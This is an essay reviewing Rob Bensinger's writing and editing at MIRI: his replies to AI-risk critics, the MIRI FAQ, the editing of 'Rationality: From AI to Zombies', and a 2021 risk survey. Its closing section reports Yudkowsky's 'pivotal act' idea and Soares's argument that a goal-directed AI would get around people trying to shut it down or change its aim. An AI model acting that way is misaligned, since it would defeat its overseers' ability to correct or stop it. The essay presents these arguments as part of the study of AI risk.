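# Rob Bensinger at MIRI: Writing, Editing and Public Commentary, 2014 to 2024

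## Explaining AI risk to newcomers and critics, 2014 and 2015

Rob Bensinger is a writer and editor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Between 2006 and 2009, he wrote several hundred blog essays on reasoning, science and values, known as the Sequences. LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI, formed around them in 2009. Bensinger posted there as RobbBB and later edited the essays into a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015).

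MIRI was small, with an annual budget of about $1 million according to *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review of the field by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Much of its research was mathematical theory about how to make a capable AI system pursue what its makers intend, which researchers now call alignment and MIRI then called "Friendly AI". *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014), a defence of the institute on the blog Slate Star Codex, credited it with seven research workshops. According to the post, the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was considered crackpottery about a decade earlier.

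Bensinger joined MIRI at the end of 2013. In a hiring notice the following March, MIRI (2014) described him as a part-time employee who worked with Yudkowsky to explain open problems in Friendly AI. His subject was naturalized induction, roughly the question of how a reasoner should learn about a world that contains the reasoner, and MIRI's *Research Updates* (2014) listed three new posts on it that month. In the same notice, MIRI introduced Nate Soares, a researcher who had worked through much of its course list before attending a workshop in December 2013. Muehlhauser (2015), in *June 2015 Newsletter*, announced that Soares would succeed him as executive director on 1 June. Bensinger (2015), in *July 2015 Newsletter*, introduced himself as "Outreach Coordinator". By October 2016 the question session *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* listed him as "Research Communications Manager", and his current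 entry on the staff page, MIRI's *Rob Bensinger*, says only "Communications".

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, which created work for an outreach coordinator like Bensinger. The book is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason and plan across most domains as well as people can, and the superintelligence that might follow it, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Bostrom thought superintelligence could come soon after AGI and could end very badly for humanity. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk voiced worries of their own, and newspapers took notice. In August 2015 a LessWrong reader asked which of its main beliefs from five years earlier MIRI had since given up. Bensinger commented on the thread that the speed of all this had greatly surprised MIRI's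 staff. The attention also brought rebuttals.

### Brooks, Searle and the January reply

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose former company makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, objected on engineering grounds in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), which Robohub reprinted from the website of his newer company. He argued that deep learning, the technique behind recent advances, lets a machine sort pictures into cats and not-cats but gives it no grasp of what a cat is and no goals. The Roomba, he wrote, has perhaps as much volition as any robot in the world, yet it does not distinguish a person from any other obstacle. He did not think faster chips would close the gap. As an example, he noted that winged machines had flown for over a century before anyone got one to land on a branch, and that this took mathematics more than computing power. He argued that an AI capable of successful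 malevolence would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools that could out-manipulate people, and enough insight into people to outwit them, which he thought would probably take centuries. He also cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts and laymen alike tended to place its arrival 15 to 25 years ahead. He concluded that nobody knows when it will arrive and that worrying about evil AI is a waste of time. The technology site Motherboard approvingly called the article an "internet suplex" against fear-mongering.

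The Berkeley philosopher John Searle objected on principle in "What Your Computer Can't Know", his review of Bostrom in The New York Review of Books of 9 October 2014. He wrote that computers have, "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". People design them to behave as if they had a psychology, but they have none. In his view, Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, did not literally play chess, because it was conscious of nothing. Searle allowed that a person might program robots to kill, but he ruled out machines setting out to kill from beliefs and desires of their own. On this view, as Levine puts it in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, the danger lies in human misuse of a tool.

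Bensinger answered both men on 8 January 2015, in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. He complained that the public argument had come to be about people's associations with the word "AI", and that both critics had matched Bostrom to the nearest evil-robot stereotype and stopped there. The complaint fits Searle, who was reviewing Bostrom's book. Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle covered in the same article, wrote to The New York Review of Books that Searle had misread him as well. The complaint fits Brooks badly, because his essay never mentions Bostrom. Brooks accuses "high profile people who are in tech but not AI" of speculating about malevolent machines, so a good part of Bensinger's reply corrects him about a book he had not discussed.

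Bensinger thought readers of this debate were likely to confuse present-day AI with AGI, the severity of a risk with how soon it might occur, and autonomous decision-making with malice.

Bensinger begins his discussion of present-day AI by clarifying terms. Researchers use "AI" to mean working techniques in machine learning, robotics or speech recognition, while Bostrom's worry is about AGI. Brooks had supposed that people worry because they mistake progress in the techniques for progress toward general intelligence. Bensinger counters that Bostrom worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied technologies on a scale of centuries, and that someone doing such work would hardly stop caring about AGI on learning that it was fifty years off. This is persuasive about Bostrom but a weak answer to Brooks, because Musk or a newspaper reader might hold exactly the mistaken belief that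 Brooks describes, and because Bensinger doesn't address Brooks's technical claims about deep learning. He adds only, in a footnote, that AGI techniques need not look like present ones.

The part on timing is stronger. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had forecast human-level AI for around 2029 by extrapolating exponential growth in technology. Bensinger calls Brooks's case against such reasoning "entirely correct" but says it doesn't apply to Bostrom. He cites a 2013 survey of the most cited authors in AI. Their median answers gave a 10% chance that AI could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070, assuming science continued without interruption. Bostrom thought these figures gave too little probability to later dates, so Searle had his position backwards in describing him as warning of an "impending apocalypse". Bensinger adds that MIRI's director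 at the time, Luke Muehlhauser, was also "relatively skeptical that we'll see AGI soon", though much less so than Brooks. Bostrom did expect rapid progress after the first AGI, once AI could take over the work of improving AI.

Bensinger gives two reasons to start work on AI safety now. The first is that safety tends to lag behind capability, so learning that AGI is 200 years away would be no comfort if safe AGI is 250 years away. The second is that the date of AGI is uncertain in both directions. Drawing on a blog comment by Sotala, he points out that Brooks mistakenly went straight from "nobody knows" to a confident forecast of his own. Bensinger writes that an observer in 1850 could reasonably have doubted that heavier-than-air flight would arrive within sixty years, but would have had no grounds for calling it centuries away.

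Besides bad forecasts, Brooks also cited unsolved problems, among them common sense, dexterity and the grounding of symbols in the world. A long list of such problems is some evidence that AGI is far off. Bensinger answers that one would need to understand AGI rather well before preferring 2500 to 2100, which limits how sure Brooks can be but doesn't show that he is wrong. Bensinger gives even less attention to the charge of wasted time. The 250-year example shows that early safety work is valuable if anybody can do it, but not that anybody can do useful work on a machine that nobody knows how to build. On that question, Bensinger points to MIRI's research guide and two precedents, post-quantum cryptography and covert channel communication.

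Bensinger argues that AI could be dangerous without malice, and contrasts the Hollywood story with Bostrom's. In the Hollywood story, AI becomes more human as it becomes smarter, until it acquires pride or resentment and rebels. In Bostrom's, programmers build systems that are ever better at planning and at testing predictive models, because these skills are useful, and such a system comes to treat people as resources or competition simply by carrying out the plans it ranks highest. Bensinger takes the mechanism from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Suppose a system sets many variables to maximise an objective that depends on only some of them. It will often push the others to extreme values if doing so raises the objective even slightly. If people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be terrible for them, even though the system has no ill will towards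 them. Bensinger cites a small-scale real example, the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty algorithms lost it $440 million in forty-five minutes in 2012.

This succeeds against Searle. He had argued that an unconscious machine cannot have real malice, but Bostrom's argument does not require malice. Bostrom had written that his definition of superintelligence was "noncommittal regarding qualia" (subjective experience). Bensinger added that passage to the post on 19 February. A person trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight controlled by Deep Blue would care much more about how good Deep Blue is at winning than about whether it meets a philosopher's definition of a chess player.

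Bensinger's long quotation from Searle should have started a few lines earlier. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, had already quoted the preceding sentences, in which Searle asks why appropriate behaviour isn't enough. Searle concedes that "for many purposes it is enough" and says nobody cares whether a computer that flies an aeroplane is conscious. He had anticipated the reply and limited his objection to malicious motives. Bensinger's case would have been shorter if he had included the concession, since a machine that can fly a plane without consciousness can also crash one. Hibbard made this argument using self-driving cars and planes. Readers continued to have trouble with the same point. Forumite (2022), in *Searle vs Bostrom*, asked the Effective Altruism Forum whether Bostrom had ever replied to Searle. A commenter called Searle's arguments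 largely irrelevant, then found the passage and reported that Searle did consider the point, but unconvincingly. Neither mentioned Bensinger's post.

Bensinger is less fair to Brooks, because he treats a doubt about AI's capabilities as a doubt about its motives. To overpower anyone, an indifferent machine would still need the other things Brooks said a malevolent AI would require, including world knowledge, tools and the ability to outwit people. Bensinger asks readers to imagine something like Deep Blue with expertise over physical objects in general. He grants that it would need more general heuristics than Deep Blue and the ability to learn the rules of unfamiliar environments, but Brooks thought those abilities were centuries away.

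### Paraphrasing a critic: Ernest Davis

A month later, on 6 February 2015, Bensinger addressed capability more directly in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a post on MIRI's blog. He was replying to *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis 2014), which disputed Bostrom's picture of an almost omnipotent machine and his view that ethical behaviour is especially hard to build in. Bensinger considered this review by Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, one of the more substantive critiques of MIRI's core assumptions. This reply too begins by correcting misreadings, noting that Bostrom never calls general intelligence easy to build, or infinite. But Bensinger then paraphrases Davis's arguments, labels them as paraphrases, and answers them.

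Davis had argued that elephants have larger brains than mice but are not superintelligent by comparison, and that thinking faster only saves time. Bensinger treats the second point as central. He replies that scientists who thought a million times faster than people, with no other advantage, could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. He adds in a note that if a discovery requires a giant particle accelerator, progress would be limited by the time needed to build it, and humans could more easily keep watch. Brooks could have used this note to support his point about hands and tools.

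Davis had also argued that an AI able to manipulate people must understand their morality, and that an AI that understands morality can surely follow it. Bensinger answers that a person can understand a stranger's motives without adopting them. He adds that programmers cannot leave the problem to the machine. They can easily tell whether an algorithm is getting better at visual puzzles, but people disagree about what counts as better on ethical questions, and the programmers would have to trust the machine's answer before they had made the machine trustworthy.

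Long quotation lets readers judge a critic's words, but Bensinger's January reply still cut Searle's in an unlucky place, and quoting left Bensinger free to respond to an attitude rather than an argument. Paraphrase risks distortion, but it also makes the writer decide what the argument is, and the reply to Davis is the better piece for that reason. That reply did not settle the dispute. When Long (2019) interviewed Davis for AI Impacts, a forecasting project, Davis still doubted that the risk was substantial and tractable enough to merit dedicated work.

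### A fresh case: the FAQ, the newsletter and the Edge.org digest

The January post corrects critics, which mainly helps people who have read them. A newcomer who has read neither Bostrom nor Brooks learns from it mainly what Bostrom does not believe. In the summer of 2015, MIRI's staff instead made their case from the beginning. Soares argued on the blog for long-term safety work, and Bensinger followed up on it a week later. The newsletter announced a new FAQ page that would grow as questions came in.

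The MIRI FAQ is credited to Rob Bensinger, and its September 2016 revision answers seven questions: what MIRI's mission is, why AI might outperform humans, why safety matters for such AI, whether researchers think it imminent, which technical problems MIRI works on, why to start early, and how to contribute. On outperforming humans, Bensinger argues that human intelligence comes from patterns in brains that silicon could also carry, and that software has further advantages such as speed and easy copying. On safety, he again uses Russell's passage on neglected variables. He illustrates the technical work with a toy goal, a system that maximises the number of diamonds in the world. If the system discovers that its physics was wrong, it has to work out what counts as a diamond in the new theory, and nobody knew how to make it do so even with unlimited computing power. Bensinger finally answers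 the charge of wasted time by arguing that the field lacks simple idealised models of correct behaviour, and that theorists such as Alan Turing and Claude Shannon made progress of that sort in the relative absence of working systems. This answer depends on such theory fitting the machines people eventually build, and Bensinger writes in the FAQ that having the theory "may not be strictly necessary".

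The FAQ also has Bensinger's fullest statement on timelines from these years. It gives slightly different dates for the expert survey from those in the January post (2023, 2048 and 2080) and does not explain the change. It also reports that only 29 of the 100 researchers had answered, which the post had left out and which should lower confidence in the figures. Most MIRI researchers roughly accepted the 10% and 50% dates and thought that AI could arrive significantly later than 2080. The experts' median estimate was a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within thirty, whereas MIRI's researchers expected the step to be relatively quick. The FAQ is much calmer in tone than Bensinger's writing on AGI ruin after 2022.

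Readers of the FAQ instead questioned whether MIRI was the right organization to work on the problem. MIRI's *Assessing our past and potential impact*, a blog post of August 2015, quotes a trader, Maxwell Fritz, who accepted that AI was a real concern but had "no idea whether MIRI are the right people to work on it". Tristan Tager, a mathematics student, asked what MIRI would do that Google wouldn't. In the FAQ, Bensinger had argued for taking the problem seriously but had said much less in support of MIRI. MIRI's summer fundraiser was nevertheless its most successful yet. MIRI's review of 2015 links the growing interest in AI safety to Bostrom's book and a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with such risks, so one cannot attribute the fundraiser's success to the explanatory pages.

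The monthly newsletter was for people already on the mailing list. In his first issue, Bensinger reported a $250,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute, Russell's appointment as a research advisor and an opening for an office manager. He compiled and introduced the newsletter, but the research in it was other people's. Much of his blog archive for late 2015 also consists of announcements of other people's papers, including one for Jessica Taylor's work on "quantilizers", a design for AI that optimises only to a limited degree.

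In November he compiled a digest with hardly any argument of his own. Edge.org had asked nearly 200 public intellectuals what they thought about machines that think, and their answers filled a 541-page book. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* extracts passages from the 32 essays by computer scientists and software engineers. Bensinger says he chose these because MIRI is interested in AI that people build from scratch, though he notes that psychologists and economists also have relevant knowledge. He discloses that four of the contributors had ties to MIRI. Brooks calls fears of runaway AI "not even remotely well grounded" and Roger Schank sees nothing to be frightened of, while Russell and Yudkowsky take the other side. Thomas Dietterich accepts that an intelligence explosion is possible but holds that engineers can prevent it by limiting the resources an automated designer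 may pass on to its creations, as they do daily when testing new devices. This is a better objection than any of Searle's, and Bensinger prints it without a reply. The Future of Life Institute carried the digest on its site on 20 November as *What to think about machines that think* (Bensinger, 2015).

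## Turning Yudkowsky's blog posts into a book

In early 2015, while answering Brooks, Searle and Davis, Bensinger was finishing a much larger job, turning Yudkowsky's Sequences into a book. Yudkowsky had posted almost daily for two years and had linked the essays to one another so heavily that newcomers had no obvious place to start. In *Rationality* (2015), the LessWrong post releasing the book, Bensinger wrote that readers had often complained about this. He thought the essays, though called sequences, were closer to "a complicated, looping web" than a line.

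Reading by date was possible but slow. A volunteer had put every post from 2006 to 2010 into one ebook, and a commenter recalled mistaking it for the Sequences until reaching a debate about AI that included only Yudkowsky's half. Date order did not fully solve the cross-reference problem either, because Yudkowsky had gone back and added references to later posts in earlier ones. In the book's preface, he ranks the poor organisation fourth among his mistakes.

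### What MIRI had done before Bensinger took over

MIRI began the project before Bensinger joined. By September 2013, a few months before his arrival, it had posted a draft table of contents on LessWrong and asked what it should add, cut or move. The draft kept most of the existing sequences as they were and mainly removed duplicates. The staff also listed, as candidates for inclusion, the posts outside the sequences that Yudkowsky had linked to most often from within them.

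Readers disagreed about how much to cut. One wanted everything in roughly chronological order with only the worst posts removed, while another warned that every extra fifty pages would probably put off a good share of the audience. Others asked MIRI to check the physics, because some people had dismissed the quantum mechanics essays over a mathematical slip about half-silvered mirrors. One commenter's wife had stopped reading at "The Simple Truth", a long allegory that the draft placed near the start.

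MIRI also asked LessWrong readers to suggest a title. Volunteers proofread the text, but a former MIRI proofreader wrote that sorting good corrections from bad ones often took as long as reading the document and finding the errors directly.

### The 2015 edition

Bensinger changed more than the draft had proposed. The book has 333 posts in twenty-six sequences, lettered A to Z and grouped into six books. He added 58 posts that had never belonged to a named sequence. He also removed 105 others, as he explained in *Announcement* (2015), shortly before the book was published. He heavily shortened the sequences on quantum physics and metaethics and left out most of the one on "fun theory", Yudkowsky's name for the study of what an ideal future would be like. The draft had left all three unchanged.

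| Book | Sequences | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| I. *Map and Territory* | 4 | What beliefs are, and why some work better than others |
| II. *How to Actually Change Your Mind* | 7 | Confirmation bias and self-deception |
| III. *The Machine in the Ghost* | 3 | Evolution, minds and concepts |
| IV. *Mere Reality* | 6 | Physics, consciousness and scientific method |
| V. *Mere Goodness* | 3 | Human values and ethics |
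| VI. *Becoming Stronger* | 3 | Yudkowsky's own errors, self-improvement and groups |

Five essays from Yudkowsky's website, written between 2003 and 2008, serve as interludes. Bensinger wrote an introduction to each of the six books and said he had written nearly all the new material, with ideas from MIRI staff and volunteers. He left the posts mostly as Yudkowsky had written them. The result ran to about 600,000 words, or 1,800 pages. In the acknowledgments, Bensinger credited Alex Vermeer with steering the book to completion and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with checking the whole book for readability and consistency.

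The LessWrong user shminux suggested the title. Bensinger chose it because a plainer one might have led people to expect a self-help book or an academic text, and he wanted readers with some tolerance for "weird intellectual topics". The zombies in the title are philosophical zombies, beings that behave exactly like conscious people but experience nothing.

Readers could pay what they wanted for the ebook, including nothing, or buy it on Amazon for $4.99, of which MIRI received about $3.50. A Creative Commons licence let anyone copy or adapt the text for non-commercial purposes. Bensinger set up a glossary of the book's jargon on the LessWrong wiki and invited readers to help write it.

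MIRI timed the release to the end of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's popular retelling of Harry Potter with a scientifically minded hero. The ebook came out on 12 March 2015, two days before the final chapter. MIRI's *Rationality* (2015) presented it as a more accessible long introduction to ideas behind the institute and the communities around it. One LessWrong user had pressed for a release on the 14th or 15th, to catch the novel's readers before they drifted away, but also worried about giving them an 1,800-page book just after they had finished a 2,000-page one. Bensinger agreed that a 300-page book would be a much easier sell and planned to promote the print volumes harder.

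### What the introductions argue

The first introduction, Bensinger's *Biases* (2015), begins by asking the reader to imagine drawing ten balls from an urn of seventy white and thirty red ones and guessing the total number of reds from that sample. The guess will often be wrong, though it will be right on average, and a larger sample will usually improve it. But if the white balls are heavier and sink, the guess will err in one direction, and drawing more balls may not help. A cognitive bias is this kind of systematic error in how a person reasons.

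Bensinger then separates rationality from the cold logic of Spock in *Star Trek*. A rational person uses feelings and intuitions when they are reliable, but has trouble telling when they are, because being biased feels the same as being unbiased. In one experiment he describes, people predicted that knowing a painter was famous would sway their judgement of a painting. It did, but afterwards they said they had been objective. Studying biases can make people more overconfident, since they learn to spot errors in others but not in themselves.

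At the start of the book, Bensinger argues that lists of biases help little, but that understanding why good reasoning works may help more. He cites research by Sebastian Serfas, which found that years of financial work did not protect people from the sunk cost fallacy, the urge to persist with something because one has already paid for it, but that accounting courses did. This is a reasonable basis for hope, but it doesn't show that reading Yudkowsky has the same effect as an accounting course. Bensinger's argument also fits poorly with the preface, where Yudkowsky says his largest mistake was teaching theory when the real difficulty lay in practice.

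The second introduction has the most mathematics. Bensinger, in *Rationality* (2015), claims that the question "What should I believe?" has a right answer even under uncertainty, and works through an example. A reader has a secret admirer who must be one of six people, one of them a classmate called Bob. With no other evidence, the odds that Bob is the admirer are 1:5. Now suppose that people wink ten times as often at someone they have a crush on, and Bob winks. Multiplying the prior odds by the strength of the evidence gives

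1:5 × 10:1 = 10:5 = 2:1

or a probability of two thirds. On these assumptions, Bensinger writes, any other level of confidence is inconsistent.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is broader than the example supports. Bob's example gives the starting odds, but people disagree about the starting odds for "do I have an immortal soul?", which Bensinger offers as another question with an objectively right answer. Multiplication cannot settle that disagreement. Bensinger returns to the problem four books later in *Beginnings* (2015), where he notes that scholars who use this kind of probability disagree about whether some starting odds are more reasonable than others, and that Yudkowsky hopes to find a standard for choosing among them.

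Bensinger also uses the later introductions to mark which of Yudkowsky's views are disputed. In *Minds* (2015), he explains that Yudkowsky came to the subject of human rationality through his work on AI and expected AI to surpass people in an intelligence explosion. He adds that forecasters and AI researchers were still debating these views and had not reached a consensus.

Yudkowsky argues at length for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. In *The World* (2015), Bensinger notes that neither he nor Yudkowsky is a physicist, lists outside sources for readers who want to check the argument, and says that a number of physicists reject many-worlds or remain agnostic. On consciousness, he cites a survey in which 56.5% of professional philosophers favoured physicalism, the view that the mind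 is wholly physical, and 27.1% opposed it.

*Ends* (2015), Bensinger's introduction to the book on ethics, is more exploratory. He asks when people should trust their snap judgements about right and wrong and when they should follow a theory, and concludes that no rule covers every case. In *Beginnings* he says that the book's definition of rationality is standard in cognitive science but that its philosophical arguments are "more controversial". His example is Newcomb's Problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers someone a clear box with a small sum and a closed box. The closed box contains a million dollars only if the predictor foresaw that the person would leave the clear box behind. Yudkowsky would take only the closed box, and Bensinger says that most decision theorists disagree.

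These warnings are fair and specific, and an admirer editing a colleague's work could easily have left them out. But they all come in Books III to VI, so a reader who stopped after two books would have seen only Bensinger's more confident writing.

### Readers' objections and the 2018 edition

Many LessWrong readers praised the book, and the keeper of an older unofficial ebook promised to add a notice at the front directing people to Bensinger's version. The most detailed criticism under the release post came from a user called Persol, who had considered buying copies for other people but decided the book would fail with them. Persol thought Bensinger and Yudkowsky were "preaching to the choir". In Persol's view, the preface, with its list of mistakes, meant little to someone who had not read the posts, and the urn example was too abstract to draw anyone in. Persol also objected that Yudkowsky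 used terms such as "probability distribution" before they were explained, and that he attacked religion so early and often that a relative of Persol's, a science-minded girl in a very religious family, would probably not be allowed to keep the book.

Kaj Sotala, whose study of AI predictions Brooks had cited, found it ironic that the urn example came right after a preface in which Yudkowsky regretted his abstract examples. He suggested counting students at a university entrance instead, with the physics department as the biased sample. He also called a sentence from the first post, "Rational agents make decisions that maximize the probabilistic expectation of a coherent utility function", jargon that MIRI could easily put into plain English.

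Bensinger accepted much of this. He had chosen the urn because it replaced several early posts on bias and because Yudkowsky returned to it later, but he agreed that the book needed a more interesting start. He proposed moving technical asides into footnotes. He was less willing to change how the book treated religion. He said hostility to religion was so "thoroughly baked into the Sequences" that removing it would require a new book, and he had preferred to reach lively examples quickly rather than keep religious readers. However, he considered revising Books I and II so that people could begin with the second and get further before reaching the attacks on religion.

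Other readers complained that the editing had changed too much or too little. One called the book "neutered" because Bensinger's edition replaced a line about messing around with "Wulky's teenage daughter" with one about insulting Wulky. This reader found the new line vaguer and weaker, but admitted that remembering the originals might have influenced that judgement. Another was disappointed that the essays had not changed more, because friends who agreed with Yudkowsky's arguments still found his examples needlessly offensive. In 2015 Bensinger mostly sided with the readers who wanted the originals.

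In *Announcing a new edition of “Rationality”* (December 2018), MIRI reported that requests from readers had led it to care more about newcomers and less about "extreme fidelity" to the blog posts. The edition's opening sequence, "Predictably Wrong", was substantially new. Important references, which Yudkowsky had often hidden behind a linked word, now appeared in full on the page, and each volume had its own glossary. Bensinger cut every essay but "Singlethink" from "Against Doublethink", a sequence on self-deception. He said he did this to keep the second volume shorter, cheaper and less intimidating. He also dropped an essay on the Robbers Cave experiment, in which psychologists set two groups of boys at a summer camp against each other, because the researchers' methods and motives had turned out to be "pretty bad".

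The revision did not resolve all of the original complaints. Bensinger cut the riddling first paragraph of *Biases: An Introduction* and its passages on Spock and on fast and slow thinking, so the urn is now the first thing a newcomer reads. Sotala's example of jargon is still in the LessWrong version of Yudkowsky's *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* (2009). The new edition was easier to read than the old one, but it was still a collection of Yudkowsky's posts. When a reader asked for a 300-page abridgement in 2015, Bensinger had already suggested that it might be more useful to write an entirely new handbook.

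### The shy librarian

Simplifying the text also created a new problem in an example about judging probabilities. In the 2015 introduction, Bensinger asks whether Steve is more likely to be a shy librarian or a shy salesperson. He writes that most people compare shyness with their stereotypes of the two jobs and forget that the United States has seventy-five times as many salespeople as librarians, an error psychologists call base rate neglect. In his shorter, blunter 2018 version, the reader meets a stranger and knows only that the person is shy. Most people guess "librarian", which Bensinger calls a mistake because salespeople are so much more common.

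The method he used for Bob shows what is missing. The odds of librarian to salesperson start at 1:75, and one must multiply them by how common shyness is in each job:

1:75 × (share of librarians who are shy : share of salespeople who are shy)

"Librarian" is therefore the better guess only if librarians are more than seventy-five times as likely as salespeople to be shy. If 80% of librarians and 5% of salespeople are shy, librarians are sixteen times as likely to be shy, and the chance that the stranger is a librarian is about 18%. If all librarians and 1% of salespeople are shy, librarians are a hundred times as likely to be shy, and the chance is about 57%.

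A commenter on the new edition complained that Bensinger never shows which case is the real one, since the number of salespeople does not by itself make "librarian" a mistake. The commenter also followed the footnote to its source, a psychology textbook by Wayne Weiten, which gives the 75-to-1 ratio without a reference and has no figures on shyness. Government and library statistics suggested a ratio of about 95 to 1, but only if cashiers are counted as salespeople. The commenter also objected that people who answer "librarian" may know that salespeople are more common but underestimate how often they are shy, which would be a different error from base rate neglect.

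Other readers defended Bensinger. Even if every librarian is shy, "librarian" is the likelier answer only if fewer than one salesperson in seventy-five is shy, which one commenter thought would be somewhat surprising. The commenter added that people who never think about the base rate are neglecting it even if they guess right. Another accused a sceptic of base rate neglect, but got the arithmetic wrong by a factor of ten.

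Bensinger's answer is probably correct for ordinary shyness. It is safer than the textbook's answer because Weiten's Steve is also withdrawn, meek, tidy and uninterested in people, all of which suggest a librarian. But Bensinger should have added a sentence giving the seventy-five-fold threshold and explaining why real salespeople are unlikely to meet it. The 2015 wording was better in this respect, because he described how people reach their answer without declaring it wrong. The complaint about people's real reasoning applies to both versions, and he cites nothing that settles it.

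### The missing volumes and the book's readers

The 2018 edition consisted of two paperbacks, *Map and Territory* at $6.50 and *How to Actually Change Your Mind* at $8. MIRI promised the other four volumes "over the coming months", but there is no sign that any of them appeared. When a reader later asked about them, a LessWrong team member replied that a complete set might come out within a year or never, because both the team and the original editors had other priorities. LessWrong's page for the whole collection, *Rationality: A-Z*, lists only the first two books as available in print.

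Readers filled some of the gap. One typeset the 2015 text and had a single-volume copy printed for about $12. Another built a website with a more attractive layout, and a group began a Brazilian Portuguese translation. In *Audio version of Rationality*, the audio publisher Castify announced a recording of more than 51 hours that included every essay except five with too much mathematics to read aloud. Someone else wrote *Rationality: Abridged* as a shorter and more accessible introduction, much like the one Persol had asked for.

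It is hard to say how many people read the book, because the public evidence is indirect. Yudkowsky's preface received more than 800 votes on LessWrong, but the site had shown it to logged-out visitors as the top post for over three years, and many new users voted on it before doing anything else there. One listener, Linda Linsefors, said the audiobook changed her mind in several small ways but no major ones, and she later worked in AI safety, mostly as an organiser. Testimony like this comes from people who finished the book and liked it. Interest has at least lasted. LessWrong users started a reading group in April 2015, and another group, at the Lighthaven venue in Berkeley, held its 65th session on the Sequences in January 2026.

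## Putting researchers' disagreements on the record

In his 2015 replies and his introductions to the book, Bensinger wrote mostly as an advocate or editor of MIRI's views. In 2021 he recorded how far people already working on the dangers of AI disagreed with MIRI and with one another.

### The 2021 survey

In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at MIRI and four other organisations would see a more than 10% chance of a disaster in which the field failed to solve some technical problem and the future permanently lost much of its value. He repeated the prediction during an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, then decided to test it.

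*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports the answers to two questions Bensinger put to about 117 people in May 2021. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts passed the questions on at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. To make "too little" concrete, he described a world in which ten thousand top researchers had 200 years to work on safety well before AGI.

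Forty-four people answered, about 38% of those asked. The median answers were 20% for the risk from too little research and 30% for the risk from AI that departs from its deployers' intentions, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Individual answers ranged from 2% to 98%. Bensinger had published his methods in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* (2021) a few days before releasing the results, and invited readers to guess what the results would be.

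Bensinger's own prediction was wrong. Of the 19 researchers who named one of the five organisations, 11 (58%) gave more than 10% on the first question. Among technical researchers alone, 10 of 15 did. The numbers are small, and five more answers above 10% would have made his prediction correct. Bensinger thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but he also wrote that the result cast some doubt on his original claim and that he should have hedged it.

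He warned readers against strong conclusions for other reasons too. People with particular views may have been more likely to reply, and some knew that he worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high. Nobody gave DeepMind as an affiliation. The wording was also ambiguous. One respondent pointed out that "drastically less" valuable could describe a ruined world or a wonderful one that could have been even better, and would have given a lower figure for ruin alone. The medians are therefore not estimates of the chance of extinction. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett ran a similar survey in August 2020 and got a median of only 10% for any kind of existential catastrophe from AI, although their broader question should have produced higher answers.

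### The 2021 conversations

A percentage doesn't explain why one specialist answers 2% and another 98%. In September 2021 MIRI set up a server on Discord, a chat service, where Yudkowsky could debate researchers who were more hopeful. He talked mainly with the alignment researchers Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah. Soares moderated the debate with Ngo. Bensinger also took part, as did Ajeya Cotra, Beth Barnes, Carl Shulman, Holden Karnofsky and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. They typed to one another live, sometimes over several days, while Ngo and Soares kept running summaries in shared documents.

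MIRI published the logs between November 2021 and February 2022, describing them as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". Bensinger had spent years deciding what to cut from Yudkowsky's essays, but the only substantive things the editors removed from the logs were the names of people who preferred anonymity. They fixed typos and a handful of confusing sentences, and added paragraph breaks, figures and links. They also moved some messages to make the conversation easier to follow, marking the changes with extra timestamps, and merged logs when a discussion switched channels. Colours distinguished the main speakers' chat from other people's, and from the summaries and comments. On the LessWrong series page, *2021 MIRI Conversations*, Bensinger lists himself as editor and poster and credits Matthew Graves with much of the formatting.

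Yudkowsky and Ngo argued about how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky expected that only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years after it was built. After that, so many would have it that somebody would destroy the world. One of the early groups would therefore have to use its AGI to remove the danger, which he called a "pivotal act". His usual example was building self-replicating nanomachines to melt all GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He said he did not plan to do this and used the example only to show how drastic the act would have to be.

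Yudkowsky thought an AI capable of such an act must search through possible courses of events and pick the ones that score best. He called this "consequentialism" and considered it very dangerous by default. Soares compared a plan found this way to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target through fog and mirrors, and so needs ways to refocus and redirect itself. In his analogy, people who try to shut the AI down or change its aim are like more fog and mirrors, so a plan good at reaching its target will tend to get around them too.

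Ngo replied that AI might come to understand the world much better than people do while being much less inclined to pursue goals in it. He thought such systems could help solve alignment before anyone built one that would try to take over. Yudkowsky thought understanding the world and pursuing goals in it had too much in common to be separated so cleanly. He compared Ngo's hope to training a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones.

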